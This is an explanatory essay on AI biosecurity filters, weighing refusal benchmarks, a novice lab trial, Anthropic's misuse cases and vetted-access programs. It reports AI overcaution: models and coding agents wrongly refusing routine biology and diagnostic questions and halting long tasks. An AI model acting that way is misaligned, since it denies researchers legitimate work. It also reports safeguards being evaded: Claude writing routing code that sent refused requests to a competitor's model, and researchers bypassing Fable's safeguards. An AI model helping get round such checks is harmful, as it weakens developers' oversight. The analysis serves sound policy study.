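The 52 models differ by more than 90 percentage points in how often they refuse the dangerous prompts, but by less than 24 points in how often they answer the harmless ones. Most answered more than 98% of the harmless prompts. SecureBio, which rounds the lowest answer rate to 75%, concludes that over-refusal affects only a minority of models and that the trade-off between safety and usefulness is real but limited.

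There is good evidence that the trade-off between refusing dangerous prompts and answering harmless ones is bounded. Opus 4.8 refused almost as many dangerous prompts as Sonnet 4.6 and answered more of the harmless ones, by at least ten percentage points. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 45.5% of the dangerous prompts in May and 73.5% in July, while its score on the harmless prompts changed by no more than about two points. But the trade-off remains for the strictest models. Eight Claude models refused more than 90% of the dangerous prompts, and none answered 90% or more of the harmless ones.

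SecureBio also says that wrongful refusals cluster at the boundary and rarely affect truly benign biology, which is mostly right. Sonnet 4.6 usually refused 33 of the harmless prompts, and 23 of those were among the 60 near the boundary. The other ten were among the 84 prompts on ordinary biology, so the model usually refused about one in eight of those, including half of the prompts on protein engineering. Opus 4.7 usually refused seven of the 84, or about one in 12. A biologist would notice these error rates, even though they are far lower than the rates near the boundary.

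Even the strictest models had gaps. One of the most dangerous subjects, which the paper leaves unnamed for safety, accounted for more than 40% of the prompts that the four strictest models answered but should have refused. Sonnet 4.6 answered half of the 12 prompts on this subject, and most of the 52 models answered all 12. If a developer's rules overlook a subject, a better rule might fix that, but blocking more textbook biology won't.

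### Why the middle set matters so much

The benchmark measures how closely a model follows SecureBio's policy for the public. This isn't quite the same as how well it separates dangerous from harmless requests, because of the 149 dual-use prompts. Sonnet 4.6 usually refused 146 of them, and SecureBio counts these refusals as correct because verified researchers are supposed to have another way to get an answer. Critics who think the public should get these answers would count the refusals as false positives. By that count, Sonnet 4.6 wrongly refused 61% of the prompts it should have answered, instead of 23%.

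As with the vaccine researcher's question, a more precise filter wouldn't settle that disagreement. The filter's apparent precision also depends on a vetted tier that researchers can use. *BioTIER* acknowledged in July 2026 that nobody had systematically deployed this kind of verification for AI biosecurity.

### How far the results carry

Fable 5 isn't among BioTIER's 52 models, so the results can't be used to check Anthropic's figures for it. Opus 4.8 is included, and it refused about 95% of the dangerous and dual-use prompts. At launch, Opus 4.8 handled the biology requests that Fable blocked, so someone whose dual-use question Fable blocked in June may have been refused by the weaker model too.

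The results also go out of date quickly. The researchers retested four models on 2 July, five to seven weeks after the first run, with the same prompts and grading. Opus 4.8 had hardly changed. Besides the rise for Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.5 had dropped from 67.2% to 52.3% on the dangerous prompts and Grok 4.20 from 80.2% to 68.0%. Almost all of Gemini's refusals now came from a filter outside the model, which had blocked nothing in May. A developer can evidently change its public default a great deal without releasing a new model.

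BioTIER also doesn't test jailbreaks, long conversations or languages other than English, and it doesn't judge whether an answer would really help an attacker. Several AI companies helped fund its development, although the paper says that funders had no say in the prompts or the analysis. Other developers have started to use BioTIER. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) gives Beam a score of 64.6% on the dangerous prompts, which ranked second among the 13 models it compared, so refusal rates like those of the strictest Claude models are still unusual.

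Other benchmarks are less reassuring about over-refusal. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) contains 47 groups of three prompts. The prompts in each group have the same framing and differ only in how risky the biology is, which makes it easier to tell whether a model reacts to the risk or to the framing. The main measure is Youden's J, the share of dangerous prompts a model refuses minus the share of harmless ones it refuses. A model that refuses everything scores 0, and a perfect one scores 1.

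In the invented example above, Youden's J is 0.73 for the original classifier at the low threshold, 0.80 at the higher one, and 0.93 for the retrained classifier. J rises with sharpening, but it also rises with the higher threshold, even though many more restricted requests get through, because it gives a one-point rise in either error rate the same weight. Anyone who expects a missed request to be catastrophic would weight the errors differently.

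In the online results for *RefusalBench*, nine models refused at least 95% of the clearly dangerous prompts, but their refusal rates on harmless prompts ranged from 3% for Grok 4.20 to 91% for Kimi K2.6. In BioTIER, by contrast, Kimi K2.6 answered nearly all harmless prompts and refused fewer than 30% of the dangerous ones. The two tests use different prompts and may count evasive answers differently. A single over-refusal rate for a model therefore means little unless one knows which prompts produced it.

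*Evaluating calibrated refusal and safe usefulness in dual-use biology settings* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) presents BioSecBench-Refusal, which gives AI agents 61 routine research tasks and 46 that conceal a hazard. LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology* reports that agents refused a significant share of the routine tasks, and attributes this partly to wording. Alarming keywords may trigger a refusal of a harmless task, while a hazard that the wording doesn't reveal goes unnoticed. If so, making such a filter stricter would mostly block more honest researchers and do little about the concealed hazards, so the developer would have to make it more precise to gain much safety.

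### One question about patient samples

A small test from September 2026 illustrates a wrongful refusal. In *Asking open models about molecular biology* (bede.im, 2026), Bede Constantinides, who works on microbial genomics, and the molecular biologist Joshua Quick describe a question from clinical metagenomics, which diagnoses infections by sequencing all the genetic material in a patient's sample. Much of that material is human, so laboratories may first break open the human cells with saponin, a soap-like substance, and destroy the released DNA with an enzyme. Quick asked several models to research how saponin acts on the cells and why the method works best in a salty solution.

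Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds to answer a question Quick had written. The older Opus 5 and four open-weight models answered it. Quick gave Opus 5 75% and the open models between 60% and 85%, depending on the model and its effort setting. All the answers were factually strong, and they differed mainly in how critically they treated conflicting studies.

A single refusal proves that the filter on Opus 5.5 could block a question about diagnosing patients, but it gives almost no information about how often this happens. A filter that stops one such question in 50 could have produced this result, and so could one that stops nearly all of them. The result might also have been different a week later. Constantinides recalls that an earlier Opus refused to explain basic terms in genetics in the same week that it freely discussed the genomes of dangerous viruses. Both researchers acknowledge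 that this is a single example, and bede.im was critical of the filters before the test. The result also isn't a check on the figures for Fable 5.2, which is a different model.

The refusal fits the pattern in BioTIER, which places the principles of diagnostic sequencing among the harmless subjects near the boundary with dangerous ones. The strictest Claude models made most of their mistakes on these subjects. The open models' answers are also unsurprising, since BioTIER found that these models seldom refuse even dangerous requests. Their availability affects how much risk a strict public filter can remove.

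To measure how common such refusals are, researchers would need a few hundred questions from working laboratories, plus graders who don't know which model wrote which answer, and would have to repeat the test every few weeks because the filters keep changing.

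## How much risk a stricter public default removes

Even a perfectly precise filter is worth having only if the answers it blocks would have helped someone do harm. The harm averted (*H* in the trade-off formula) is small if the model adds little to what an attacker could do anyway, if the attacker can get the same help elsewhere, or if the filter mostly stops people who were never going to attack anyone.

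A stricter default should get credit only for preventing harm that a looser one would have allowed. Anthropic's models have blocked help with known biological weapons since 2025, and both sides can accept those filters. They disagree about the wider block on dual-use biology that came with Fable 5.

### A laboratory trial with novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public experiment on whether AI models help beginners in a real laboratory. In the summer of 2025, the researchers gave 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates with little laboratory experience, eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory. A randomly chosen half could use the internet but no AI models. The other half could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched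 off. Nobody taught either group how to do the work. The five tasks ranged from measuring small volumes of liquid to producing a type of virus used in gene therapy, and together they stood in for the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence.

Four of the 77 people with AI models (5.2%) completed the three central tasks, which was the main test, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). That difference is well within chance. The models seemed to help most with growing cells, where 68.8% of people succeeded with them and 55.3% without. This gap was just short of statistical significance overall, but it was significant among people who attended nearly every session.

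After seeing these results, Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI help made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62, so the true effect could be anything from a slight hindrance to more than a doubling. They also divided the tasks into 22 steps, and at 21 of them a larger share of the AI group succeeded. AI apparently helped people to start the tasks and get further, even if few more of them finished.

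Whether a factor of 1.4 is worth worrying about depends on how many people would try to build a weapon, how likely they were to succeed without the model, and how many people a success would kill. No trial can measure these, so people who agree about the trial can still disagree about the default. If a thousand novices with only the internet each have a one in 100,000 chance of completing a weapon, multiplying that chance by 1.4 adds 0.004 expected successes. The added risk is negligible if a success would kill ten people, but it amounts to 40,000 expected deaths if a success would start a pandemic that kills ten million.

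The trial was also too small to detect an effect reliably. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, but so few people in either group finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The lack of a significant result is therefore weak evidence that AI had no effect.

Participants started with systems such as Claude Opus 4 and OpenAI's o3, and developers have since released several generations of stronger models. The participants also weren't especially skilled users. They had four hours of training, 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for the model to look at, and both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as an estimate of the worst case, particularly once people connect models to tools that automate laboratory work. A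 team at RAND, a US research organisation, has been exploring how AI agents could lower the expertise needed to make a bioweapon, according to Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026).

The work in the trial was in some ways easier than an attacker's would be. Participants got a working laboratory and materials, and they did the tasks separately instead of as one project. A novice attacker would have to find the money, space and supplies without attracting attention.

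The trial is good evidence that models can outperform experts on written biology tests, as they already did when it began, without turning beginners into competent laboratory workers. The models often gave wrong genetic sequences and recommended the wrong materials, and a novice may not notice such errors. A developer that justifies a strict default with test scores alone still has to show that those scores translate into practical help for novices.

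The trial compared unfiltered models with no models, so the difference between the two groups is also a rough upper limit on the uplift that any public default could have removed for that generation of models. A default that falls back to a weaker model would have removed less.

### What developers find in stronger models

Anthropic widened its filters for Fable 5 with more skilled users in mind than the novices in this trial. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), its September report on abuses it had found, says that tests in 2025 clearly put Opus 4 and Sonnet 4.5 well below the level at which they could help a sophisticated user with dangerous research. Anthropic can no longer give that assurance for its current models, and it describes the stronger safeguards as a precaution.

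Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the safety report released with the models, concluded that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Anthropic still judged that the model had not crossed the CB-2 threshold. A model crosses that threshold if it could replace the rare expertise a well-funded team needs to develop a novel chemical or biological weapon. Anthropic has since reached the same judgement on Mythos 5.1 and 5.2.

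The newsletter thezvi quotes the expert exercise behind the latest judgement. Participants used Mythos 5.2 for up to 16 hours on a scenario about either viruses that infect bacteria or rare earths. Thirteen of the 16 people in the virus scenario and 14 of the 16 in the rare-earths scenario said they could not have completed the task in that time without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the reports without it would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. Yet no report so far has scored above three out of ten for feasibility. The model cited papers that were only superficially relevant and presented small variations on existing work as new ideas.

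Judging by these results, the model saves specialists a lot of desk work but doesn't supply good judgement. A weapons program that needs years of laboratory work would gain little from cutting 15 working days to two once, but it could gain a good deal from doing so at every stage. These results are weaker evidence than Hong and colleagues' because they rest on what participants and graders believed would have happened without the model.

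thezvi agrees that Mythos 5.2 doesn't cross CB-2 but criticises the way Anthropic decides. The company collects many measurements and then makes an overall judgement, without saying in advance which result would have changed its mind. As each model does slightly better than the last, thezvi doubts that this method would catch a sudden jump before it mattered. The outside critique of the Mythos 5.1 assessment also accepted Anthropic's conclusion, while pointing out that fewer than ten experts may have taken part in some of the tests. It suspected that one automated test understated the model's ability, because by its estimate the human participants had had between two and ten times as many resources.

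Other critics think developers exaggerate the danger. After Anthropic introduced stricter protections for Opus 4 as a "precautionary and provisional action", Ho and Berg (2025) asked in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* whether such tests are useful evidence of amateurs' ability to develop real weapons. An anonymous biologist goes further in *Anthropic, please don’t ruin bio for everyone*, a guest post published shortly after the launch of Fable 5. The biologist accuses Anthropic of making strong public claims about biological risk on weak public evidence that its models are competent at biology, and fears that these claims will bring harsh regulation of the whole field.

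Many security specialists agree with the developers. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reports a survey of more than 100 national security experts, 70% of whom believed that AI meaningfully increases the risk of someone developing a bioweapon or will do so within two to three years. They thought the main threat was that AI would lower the barrier for less skilled people and states. The survey is a useful record of informed opinion, but it is hard to be confident about the size of the effect, because the only large laboratory trial of less skilled people found a modest and uncertain one.

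Both sets of critics share an underlying complaint that Anthropic's evidence is too thin to show how much its models help. Such thin evidence is consistent with a large effect as well as a small one. A developer can reasonably act on a small chance of catastrophe, but it should then present the strict default as a precaution against a risk it can't measure. Anthropic can't also claim to have shown that its models would help someone build a new weapon, because it found that they have not reached the level it set for that.

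### When attackers can use another model

A model gives little uplift if another model would have helped the user just as much. SecureBio puts open-weight models only about four months behind closed ones in capability, in line with Epoch AI's 2026 estimate. In SecureBio's BioTIER tests, even the most cautious open-weight model refused fewer than half of the dangerous prompts. SecureBio concludes that the strictest closed models offer little practical security if capable, permissive open-weight ones are freely available.

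The refusal figures may understate the problem, since people who have a model's weights can retrain it to stop refusing. But a permissive model that gives bad advice is a poor substitute, and BioTIER doesn't measure the quality of answers. The best open-weight model did better than Opus 5 on Quick's single question about patient samples, so that result gives little support to defenders of a stricter default.

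If open-weight models match a closed model's abilities after four months, a strict default on the closed model reduces risk only temporarily. Suppose unrestricted access to a new ability would add 12 units of harm a year. Blocking it in the closed model would prevent four units of harm in the first four months and almost none afterward, but honest users would keep being refused answers until the developer lifted the block.

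If the most advanced models keep improving, though, each new one will have abilities that open-weight models lack, and a strict default can delay public access to those abilities by a few months. The delay is more useful if governments and laboratories use it to prepare. The case for a block is therefore much stronger for abilities only the newest models have, such as predicting how genetic changes will affect a virus, than for explaining methods that last year's models already explained well. The four-month lag is also an average over general abilities, and it could be shorter or longer for the parts of biology that matter here.

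The value of a block also depends on the attacker's skill. Beginners in Hong and colleagues' trial struggled to get accurate answers from the best models available at the time, and a weaker model would presumably help them less. Experts can spot a bad answer and work around it. A well-resourced group can also pay for the hardware to run a large open-weight model and for people to adapt it. Switching to an open-weight model is therefore easiest for the kind of attacker Anthropic named when it widened its filters, at least for abilities that open-weight models have already matched.

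Attackers can also use AI models other than chatbots, and the public default of Claude or ChatGPT has no effect on those. Bettelheim and Owens report that a Stanford team used a different kind of generative AI to design a synthetic virus, and that developers often release specialised biological models without basic safety assessments.

Anthropic's misuse report contains two examples of substitution, and they support different conclusions. In one, the company's classifier blocked requests from a platform serving dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic offers no service. The platform's developers responded by using a competitor's model for the requests that Claude would refuse. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator was back within days. The operator had an automated test that failed if a sensitive request reached Claude instead of a more permissive model. Claude wrote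 much of the code after the operator described the job as reducing over-refusal.

In the other example, a researcher working on bird flu got around the regional block but not the classifiers on Anthropic's stronger models. The researcher then spent weeks exchanging thousands of messages with two of the company's weakest models. Anthropic estimates that these gave mostly clerical help with data analysis, study planning and writing, and much less help than a stronger model could have. The researcher could presumably have tried another company's model but, as far as Anthropic could see, kept using Claude. A block can evidently reduce uplift even when alternatives exist, because some people don't look for the best one.

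Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, notes that Anthropic didn't say which competitor's model the platform used, or whether that model answered. If it refused too, the scientists gained nothing by using it. The value of one developer's strictness therefore depends on what other developers do. Gounder quotes a statement from Tom Inglesby, director of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, that no US policy requires developers to test their models for this kind of danger.

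Driving people away also makes them harder to monitor. Anthropic learned about these projects because the scientists were using Claude, and it lost sight of the platform's most sensitive requests once the platform sent them elsewhere. No developer can see what someone does with an open-weight model on their own computers. A looser default would let a company watch more of this activity, but that would not justify letting the model provide the missing piece of a weapon. When the model's help would be of modest value, the information may be worth more than the block.

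### Five cases whose purpose nobody could establish

The two examples belong to a set of five that Anthropic published in September 2026. It said it knew of no company that had previously disclosed evidence that people might be using its products to develop biological weapons. All five involved working scientists or services that supplied them. Anthropic withheld their names and countries and said it was not claiming that any of them intended harm.

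| Research | What the classifier did | What the scientists got |
|---|---|---|
| Making the chikungunya virus more harmful | Blocked the grant application | A detour to a competitor's model, and later some editing help from Claude |
| Adapting bird flu to mammals | Blocked the work on stronger models | Weeks of mostly clerical help from weak models |
| Poxvirus genes that suppress immunity | Let it through | A complete grant application in about an hour |
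| Venom molecules, mainly for new medicines | Largely let it through | A catalogue of molecules and a system for optimising them |
| Redesigning toxins | Largely let it through | Research help and progress reports with the toxins' names left vague |

The classifier made a difference in two cases, so Gounder's headline summary that Anthropic "voluntarily blocked five concerning chats" gives it too much credit. Anthropic says the classifier let the work on toxins through by design, because it was meant to keep novices away from known mass-casualty weapons. Anthropic responded mainly by banning accounts, and in at least three cases the accounts had broken its rules on where people may use Claude.

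The report also provides little evidence about Fable 5's strict default, because none of these scientists used Fable or Mythos. Fable's filters would probably have blocked more of the work, but from August they sent blocked requests to Opus 5, the model that wrote the poxvirus application from the central hypothesis to the statistical plan. For a project like that, the stricter default would have removed only what Fable 5 could add to Opus 5's work.

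Anthropic's Jacob Klein told Volz, in *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, that the company didn't know whether the chikungunya research was meant for a weapon, only that such work at a military institution was concerning. Andrew Weber, a former US assistant secretary of defense who reviewed the report before its release, went well beyond that. He told Volz the cases were "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using leading models, and he wants to limit models this capable in biology to trusted researchers.

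*How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses* (Kaelber, 2026) summarises the five cases as requests for help enhancing pathogens or toxins. That fits the first two, but the poxvirus proposal involved deleting a gene to weaken a virus, and the venom project's stated aim was to find painkillers and antidepressants. Anthropic included these two because the same knowledge could serve the opposite purpose, but that is true of a lot of biology.

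Gregory Koblentz, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, raised an objection similar to Gounder's. He said the pathogens are current threats to public health, and that armies, including the US Army, study infectious diseases to protect their troops. He thought no one could tell from the report whether the work was connected to a weapons program. To judge that, he would want to see the scientists' publications, their institution's affiliations and funding, and other evidence about the country's activities.

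In *Anthropic Park 2*, the virologist Wain-Hobson replies to the sceptics that the users in all five cases tried to hide their identity, which conscientious scientists have no reason to do. This is the best argument for suspicion, but some honest scientists do have a reason to hide. Anthropic bars people in some countries from using Claude, so a scientist there has to hide to get the help that a colleague in Boston gets openly. An unnamed biosecurity expert told Gounder that the cases were compatible with this explanation. In the chikungunya and poxvirus cases, a reseller stood between the scientists and Anthropic and did at least some of the hiding. The request to keep the toxins' names vague in progress reports is harder to explain this way, although ordinary secrecy about unpublished or state-funded work could account for it.

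Marc Eloit, a virologist retired from the Institut Pasteur whom Wain-Hobson quotes, said that in every case he had seen in the report, scientists could have done the work without AI, but that AI puts such methods within reach of more people. Anthropic treats the cases as evidence that scientists linked to states of concern seek out its models, not that Claude is bringing an attack closer. A separate search of 30 days of activity associated with hostile states' institutions found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

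These cases give defenders of vetted access considerable support. In the chikungunya case, Anthropic became more worried when it noticed the military institute, which shows that who was asking mattered. In the toxin cases, the company concluded that no classifier could allow the benefit while preventing the harm, and that trusted-user programs were the only safe way to offer its most advanced biology capabilities. The users also looked like ordinary customers. If the public default is permissive, a state laboratory can use it by opening a consumer account.

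But critics can point out that none of the five cases involves a student, a hobbyist or an independent scientist working alone. Anthropic chose the cases because they were notable, so the absence of such people doesn't prove that they are harmless. Still, the most detailed public account of suspected misuse contains no direct evidence about the group that a strict default burdens most.

The cases also cast doubt on what vetting would check. The bird flu researcher worked in what Anthropic calls a credible institutional context, and the poxvirus application came from a state-associated infectious disease laboratory with access to high-containment facilities. These scientists had the credentials that a vetted tier looks for. The most obvious difference between them and an acceptable applicant was the country they worked in. Rejecting them for that reason may be sensible security policy, but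 it sorts applicants by government rather than intention, and a dangerous scientist in an approved country would still have the right credentials.

### Insiders

Such scientists are a real concern. In the best-known American case, someone posted letters containing anthrax spores to news organisations and two US senators in 2001, killing five people and making 17 others ill. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins had prepared and sent them alone. Ivins was a microbiologist who had spent decades working on anthrax vaccines at the US Army's biodefence laboratory in Maryland.

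Ivins died by suicide in 2008, before prosecutors charged him, so no court tested the case. In 2011 a committee of the US National Research Council found that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the spores came from. The genetic evidence was consistent with the FBI's claim that they derived from a flask that Ivins was responsible for, but didn't prove it. The committee did confirm that the letters contained a strain that laboratories used for research. That makes someone with laboratory access a likely source, whether or not it was Ivins.

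If the FBI was right about Ivins, a strict public default would not have stopped the attack. He already knew how to work with anthrax and had access to it, and an AI company would have had every reason to approve him for a vetted tier. Insiders may also gain less from a model than their expertise suggests, because someone who has spent a career on one organism needs little help with it. A model would be more useful to them in a neighbouring field, where they know enough to judge its answers but still need help.

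The FBI's investigation of the 2001 anthrax attacks also suggests how hard vetting scientists can be. The FBI could search homes, seize samples and interview colleagues, yet it spent years pursuing another scientist, Steven Hatfill, whom the Justice Department cleared in 2008. An AI company reading an application form has far less evidence.

Sometimes the applicant doesn't know the purpose of the work either. Anthropic's report cites Biopreparat, the Soviet program that developed biological weapons behind a civilian front. Most of its thousands of researchers believed they were doing basic or defensive science. Ken Alibek, its former deputy director, described colleagues who learned the truth only when promoted into an inner circle. A sincere scientist in such an institution would pass a test of personal honesty, so a developer would have to investigate the institution as well.

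Neither example shows how often insiders attack, and such attacks seem to be very rare. But a strict public default can reduce only the danger from outsiders, and only to the extent that the model would have helped them and they can't get the same help from another model. It doesn't reduce the danger from approved scientists, and a vetted tier that gives them a stronger model may increase it.

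## Who can enter a vetted tier, and what the others lose

OpenAI tries to limit the danger from insiders by making vetted customers watch their own staff. In the terms attached to its *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*, OpenAI asks customers to confirm that they have channels for reporting misconduct, controls such as background checks where appropriate, and a named person who monitors how staff use the program. A large drug company already has all of this, but a scientist who works alone has neither staff nor a supervisor. Rules that make misuse by insiders less likely can therefore also reduce the number of researchers who get access.

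### What applicants must show

OpenAI runs two main programs for biologists. One of them, Trusted Access for Biology Research, loosens the restrictions on the models OpenAI sells to everyone. Applicants must have a verifiable identity and affiliation, and the authority to apply for their organization. The research must also fit the institution's mission. Organizations without an existing OpenAI contract can apply, and the company's standard services agreement covers them.

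OpenAI has stricter access requirements for GPT-Rosalind, its specialised model for biologists. OpenAI's *Request access* says the company looks for research with a clear public benefit, strong oversight and enterprise-grade security. Whoever submits the form must pass a government ID check. OpenAI calls this a limited release and warns that it may have to turn applicants away for now.

Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program provides access to Claude Mythos 5.2. Anthropic invites "life sciences researchers" to apply but describes the users as vetted organizations, and its product page doesn't give the criteria for approval.

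| | OpenAI: Trusted Access for Biology Research | OpenAI: GPT-Rosalind | Anthropic: Life Sciences Verification Program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who gets access | Vetted organizations | Eligible institutions | Vetted organizations |
| What they must show | Identity, affiliation, authority to apply, research purpose, oversight of staff | Public benefit, governance, secure systems, ID of the person applying | Not given on the product page |
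| Countries | No limit apparent | US only at launch | US only in September 2026; no current list apparent |
| Data retention | No special rule apparent | No special rule apparent | 30 days by default |
| Price | No separate price apparent | No separate price apparent | From $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens |

At Anthropic's prices, a project in which Mythos reads five million tokens (pieces of words) of papers and data and writes half a million would cost $60. Long automated runs can cost far more, but for a funded laboratory the price is probably a smaller obstacle than the vetting.

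Data retention could keep out some organizations that would otherwise qualify, such as a company with secret compounds or a hospital with patient records. Anthropic is preparing a system that monitors for misuse while the data stay on the customer's own infrastructure. Until that system is ready, some computer-security customers whose existing agreements bar Anthropic from storing their data can keep those agreements for Mythos 5.2. Anthropic mentions no such exception for life scientists.

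Neither company appears to have published how many organizations have applied, how many it has approved or how long they wait. Without those figures, outsiders cannot calculate coverage, and the eligibility rules give only an upper limit. Suppose eligible organizations account for 60% of legitimate demand, those that apply account for half of that demand, and those approved account for 80% of the applicants' demand. Coverage is then 24%. In the earlier example, the developer needed more than about 41% to justify refusing the public.

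### From drug companies to the curious public

Pharmaceutical companies have the clearest route to vetted access. Amgen and Moderna were among the first customers for GPT-Rosalind, and companies of that size have lawyers, security staff and compliance offices to handle an application. OpenAI can also approve its mainline models for life-sciences diligence, which covers the checks an investor makes before buying into a biotech company. An investment firm may therefore qualify more easily than a self-employed virologist.

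The head of a university laboratory can describe its research, but someone in the central administration usually has to agree to the contract clause that makes the university cover claims from third parties. OpenAI exempts government bodies from this clause if the law forbids them to accept it, which may help some public universities. Approval also covers only the activities described in the application, so a university approved for cancer genomics may have to go back to OpenAI when another laboratory wants help with virology.

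These administrative details greatly affect how much of the valuable research a vetted tier covers. Universities do much of the basic research in the disputed fields, and drug companies alone can't replace them. A vetted tier could serve a large part of the demand if a few hundred research universities joined, but it will serve little of it if their legal offices take a year to decide, even though all of them were eligible from the start.

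Small universities can apply to OpenAI on the same terms, but they may have nobody who handles such requests. In *Censoring policies for Biology in the name of the 'Trusted Access'*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a self-described virologist in Taiwan wrote that their university had no institutional account and no budget for one, so researchers there paid for personal accounts. That shouldn't rule the university out, since the application form allows for organizations without an account. But the virologist would still need someone with the authority to apply, and reported getting only circular advice from the help center's chatbot.

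Researchers in poorer countries face the same difficulty with less money, and the US-only launches of GPT-Rosalind and Mythos 5.1 left them out altogether.

Students depend on a supervisor or university for access. OpenAI can approve "institutionally supervised scientific education", so a university could in principle get access for a course. A doctoral student whose university hasn't applied appears to have no route, however experienced. Another participant in the same thread, a student, described five years of immunology research in the United States and a personal account that the department paid for. The student had already given OpenAI an identity document and asked why individuals could not apply.

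Community laboratories are shared workspaces where members of the public can do biology. OpenAI doesn't exclude them by name, and one set up as a nonprofit could apply as an organization, but it would have trouble meeting the conditions. For GPT-Rosalind, OpenAI wants organizations to give access only to people with a defined and approved need, whereas a community laboratory is meant to be open to anyone interested. For the mainline models, the laboratory's volunteers would have to report any suspected misuse within 24 hours.

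Independent scientists can't realistically join any of these programs. A scientist could register a company, but OpenAI's examples of suitable controls include dividing sensitive duties among several people, which a one-person company can't do. Independent scientists can still use AI for biology outside the vetted tiers. Claude Science, a research workbench that Anthropic launched in June 2026, is open to individuals with a paid subscription and comes set up for fields such as genomics and structural biology. It runs on Anthropic's existing models, so it offers better tools but no promise of looser filters.

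Whether clinicians can enter a vetted tier depends on where they work, and what they lose outside it depends on what they ask. A hospital can apply to OpenAI for access for clinical and public-health work, while a family doctor with a small practice is in much the same position as an independent scientist. The doctor probably loses less, because Anthropic meant its August update to let through questions about symptoms and lab results. A hospital microbiologist developing a new diagnostic test has more to lose, as Joshua Quick's blocked question about patient samples showed.

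Curious members of the public have no way into a vetted tier, and neither company suggests they should. Most need only a correct explanation of a news story or a blood test, which a fallback model can usually provide. Each person loses little when a filter works as intended, but they far outnumber scientists, so even a low rate of wrongful blocks affects many people.

### Cheaper access without looser filters

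Anthropic also runs programs that make Claude cheaper for scientists, and these reach smaller laboratories than the verification program probably will. The 10,000 subscriptions it announced in August are open to the head of a laboratory at any academic or nonprofit research institution. Anthropic checks that person, who can then add the rest of the laboratory. A standard subscription is free for a year, and one with five times the usage limit costs $15 a month.

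Laboratories that need more can apply to the AI for Science program, which offers up to $50,000 in credits per project. In August, Anthropic said any researcher could apply, although it has also described the program as for researchers attached to research institutions. In October, Anthropic's *AI for Science expands to foundations and research institutions* (2026) announced partnerships with 20 foundations, institutions and research groups around the world.

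A defender of strict limits can't count these subscriptions towards coverage. When Anthropic announced them, it said that biologists and chemists would for now have to use its Opus models, because Fable would keep blocking professional biology. The same subscription therefore gives a physicist the stronger model and a virologist the weaker one. It helps the virologist pay for Claude, but it doesn't lift the filter on her work.

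These programs show that Anthropic can check people in small laboratories. It lets the head of a laboratory vouch for others, and it checks research-credit applications for biosecurity risks. A scientist could pass that check, receive thousands of dollars in credits and still find that Fable blocks her questions about the project. Anthropic can fairly reply that a check good enough for awarding credits may not be good enough for a model that could help design a virus. But since the company already reviews small applicants one by one to give away credits, the cost of doing so is a weaker reason for leaving them out.

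### How nationality enters

On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department directed Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to ERP Today's *Anthropic’s Ban Lift and Claude Science Launch Test the New Rules*, Anthropic disabled the models for everyone because it couldn't reliably verify nationality in real time. Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide on 1 July. With the government's approval, it restored Mythos 5 for a set of US organizations.

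Before the suspension, researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable's safeguards and used the model to identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic said that their report had prompted the government's concerns. The company then trained a new classifier that it says blocks the technique more than 99% of the time. Biology didn't cause the suspension, and biologists lost the models along with everyone else, so the episode isn't evidence that the government considered foreign biologists a threat.

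The order was hard to comply with because a company can often guess from an internet connection that someone is in Boston, but not whether she is American or Brazilian. A company that has checked its customers' passports could carry out the same order within hours and keep serving Americans. Defenders of vetted access can count that as an advantage, since fewer people would lose a useful tool. But checking passports would also make it much easier for a government to cut off scientists because of their citizenship, including those who work in American laboratories.

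Nationality could matter in biology too, because Anthropic developed its verification program with the US government. The product page for Mythos 5.2 doesn't mention citizenship, so it is unclear whether a foreign researcher at an approved American institute may use the model.

Limiting access by country also caps coverage. Anthropic applies Fable's public default worldwide, so it restricts scientists everywhere. If only US organizations can use Mythos, the vetted tier can't serve more than the American share of legitimate demand. If that share were 40%, coverage would fall just short of the 41% required in the earlier example, even if Anthropic admitted every legitimate US researcher on the first day.

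It is sensible for Anthropic to start the program where it can check applicants most easily, and, as defenders could point out, it can add other countries later. But until it does, the tier can't justify the restriction on scientists in those countries.

### What people outside the programs report

The Taiwanese virologist was writing in a thread started by an academic who had been relying on Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, to work through the night before a deadline in August 2026. Codex stopped without warning and displayed a notice that eligible researchers could apply for trusted access. When the academic asked for whatever part of the answer was allowed, the same notice appeared. The academic reported using OpenAI's products for genomics, teaching and laboratory planning, and said something similar had happened a year earlier.

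A count of blocked requests would understate this kind of loss, because one block can stop a long task. If a filter has an independent 1% chance of wrongly blocking each step, a 100-step task would finish without interruption only about 37% of the time. As scientists give AI agents longer tasks, an error rate that is tolerable in a chat can make an agent too unreliable to run unattended overnight.

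The academic was particularly worried about scientists in Brazil and other countries where computing power, specialised software and laboratory reagents are harder to get. AI tools could narrow that gap, but the academic feared that broad restrictions would add another barrier. This is a good reason to doubt that requests from outside large institutions are worth less. A researcher at Moderna can ask a colleague if a model doesn't answer, but someone at a small university may have no such colleague, so the answer could be worth more to her.

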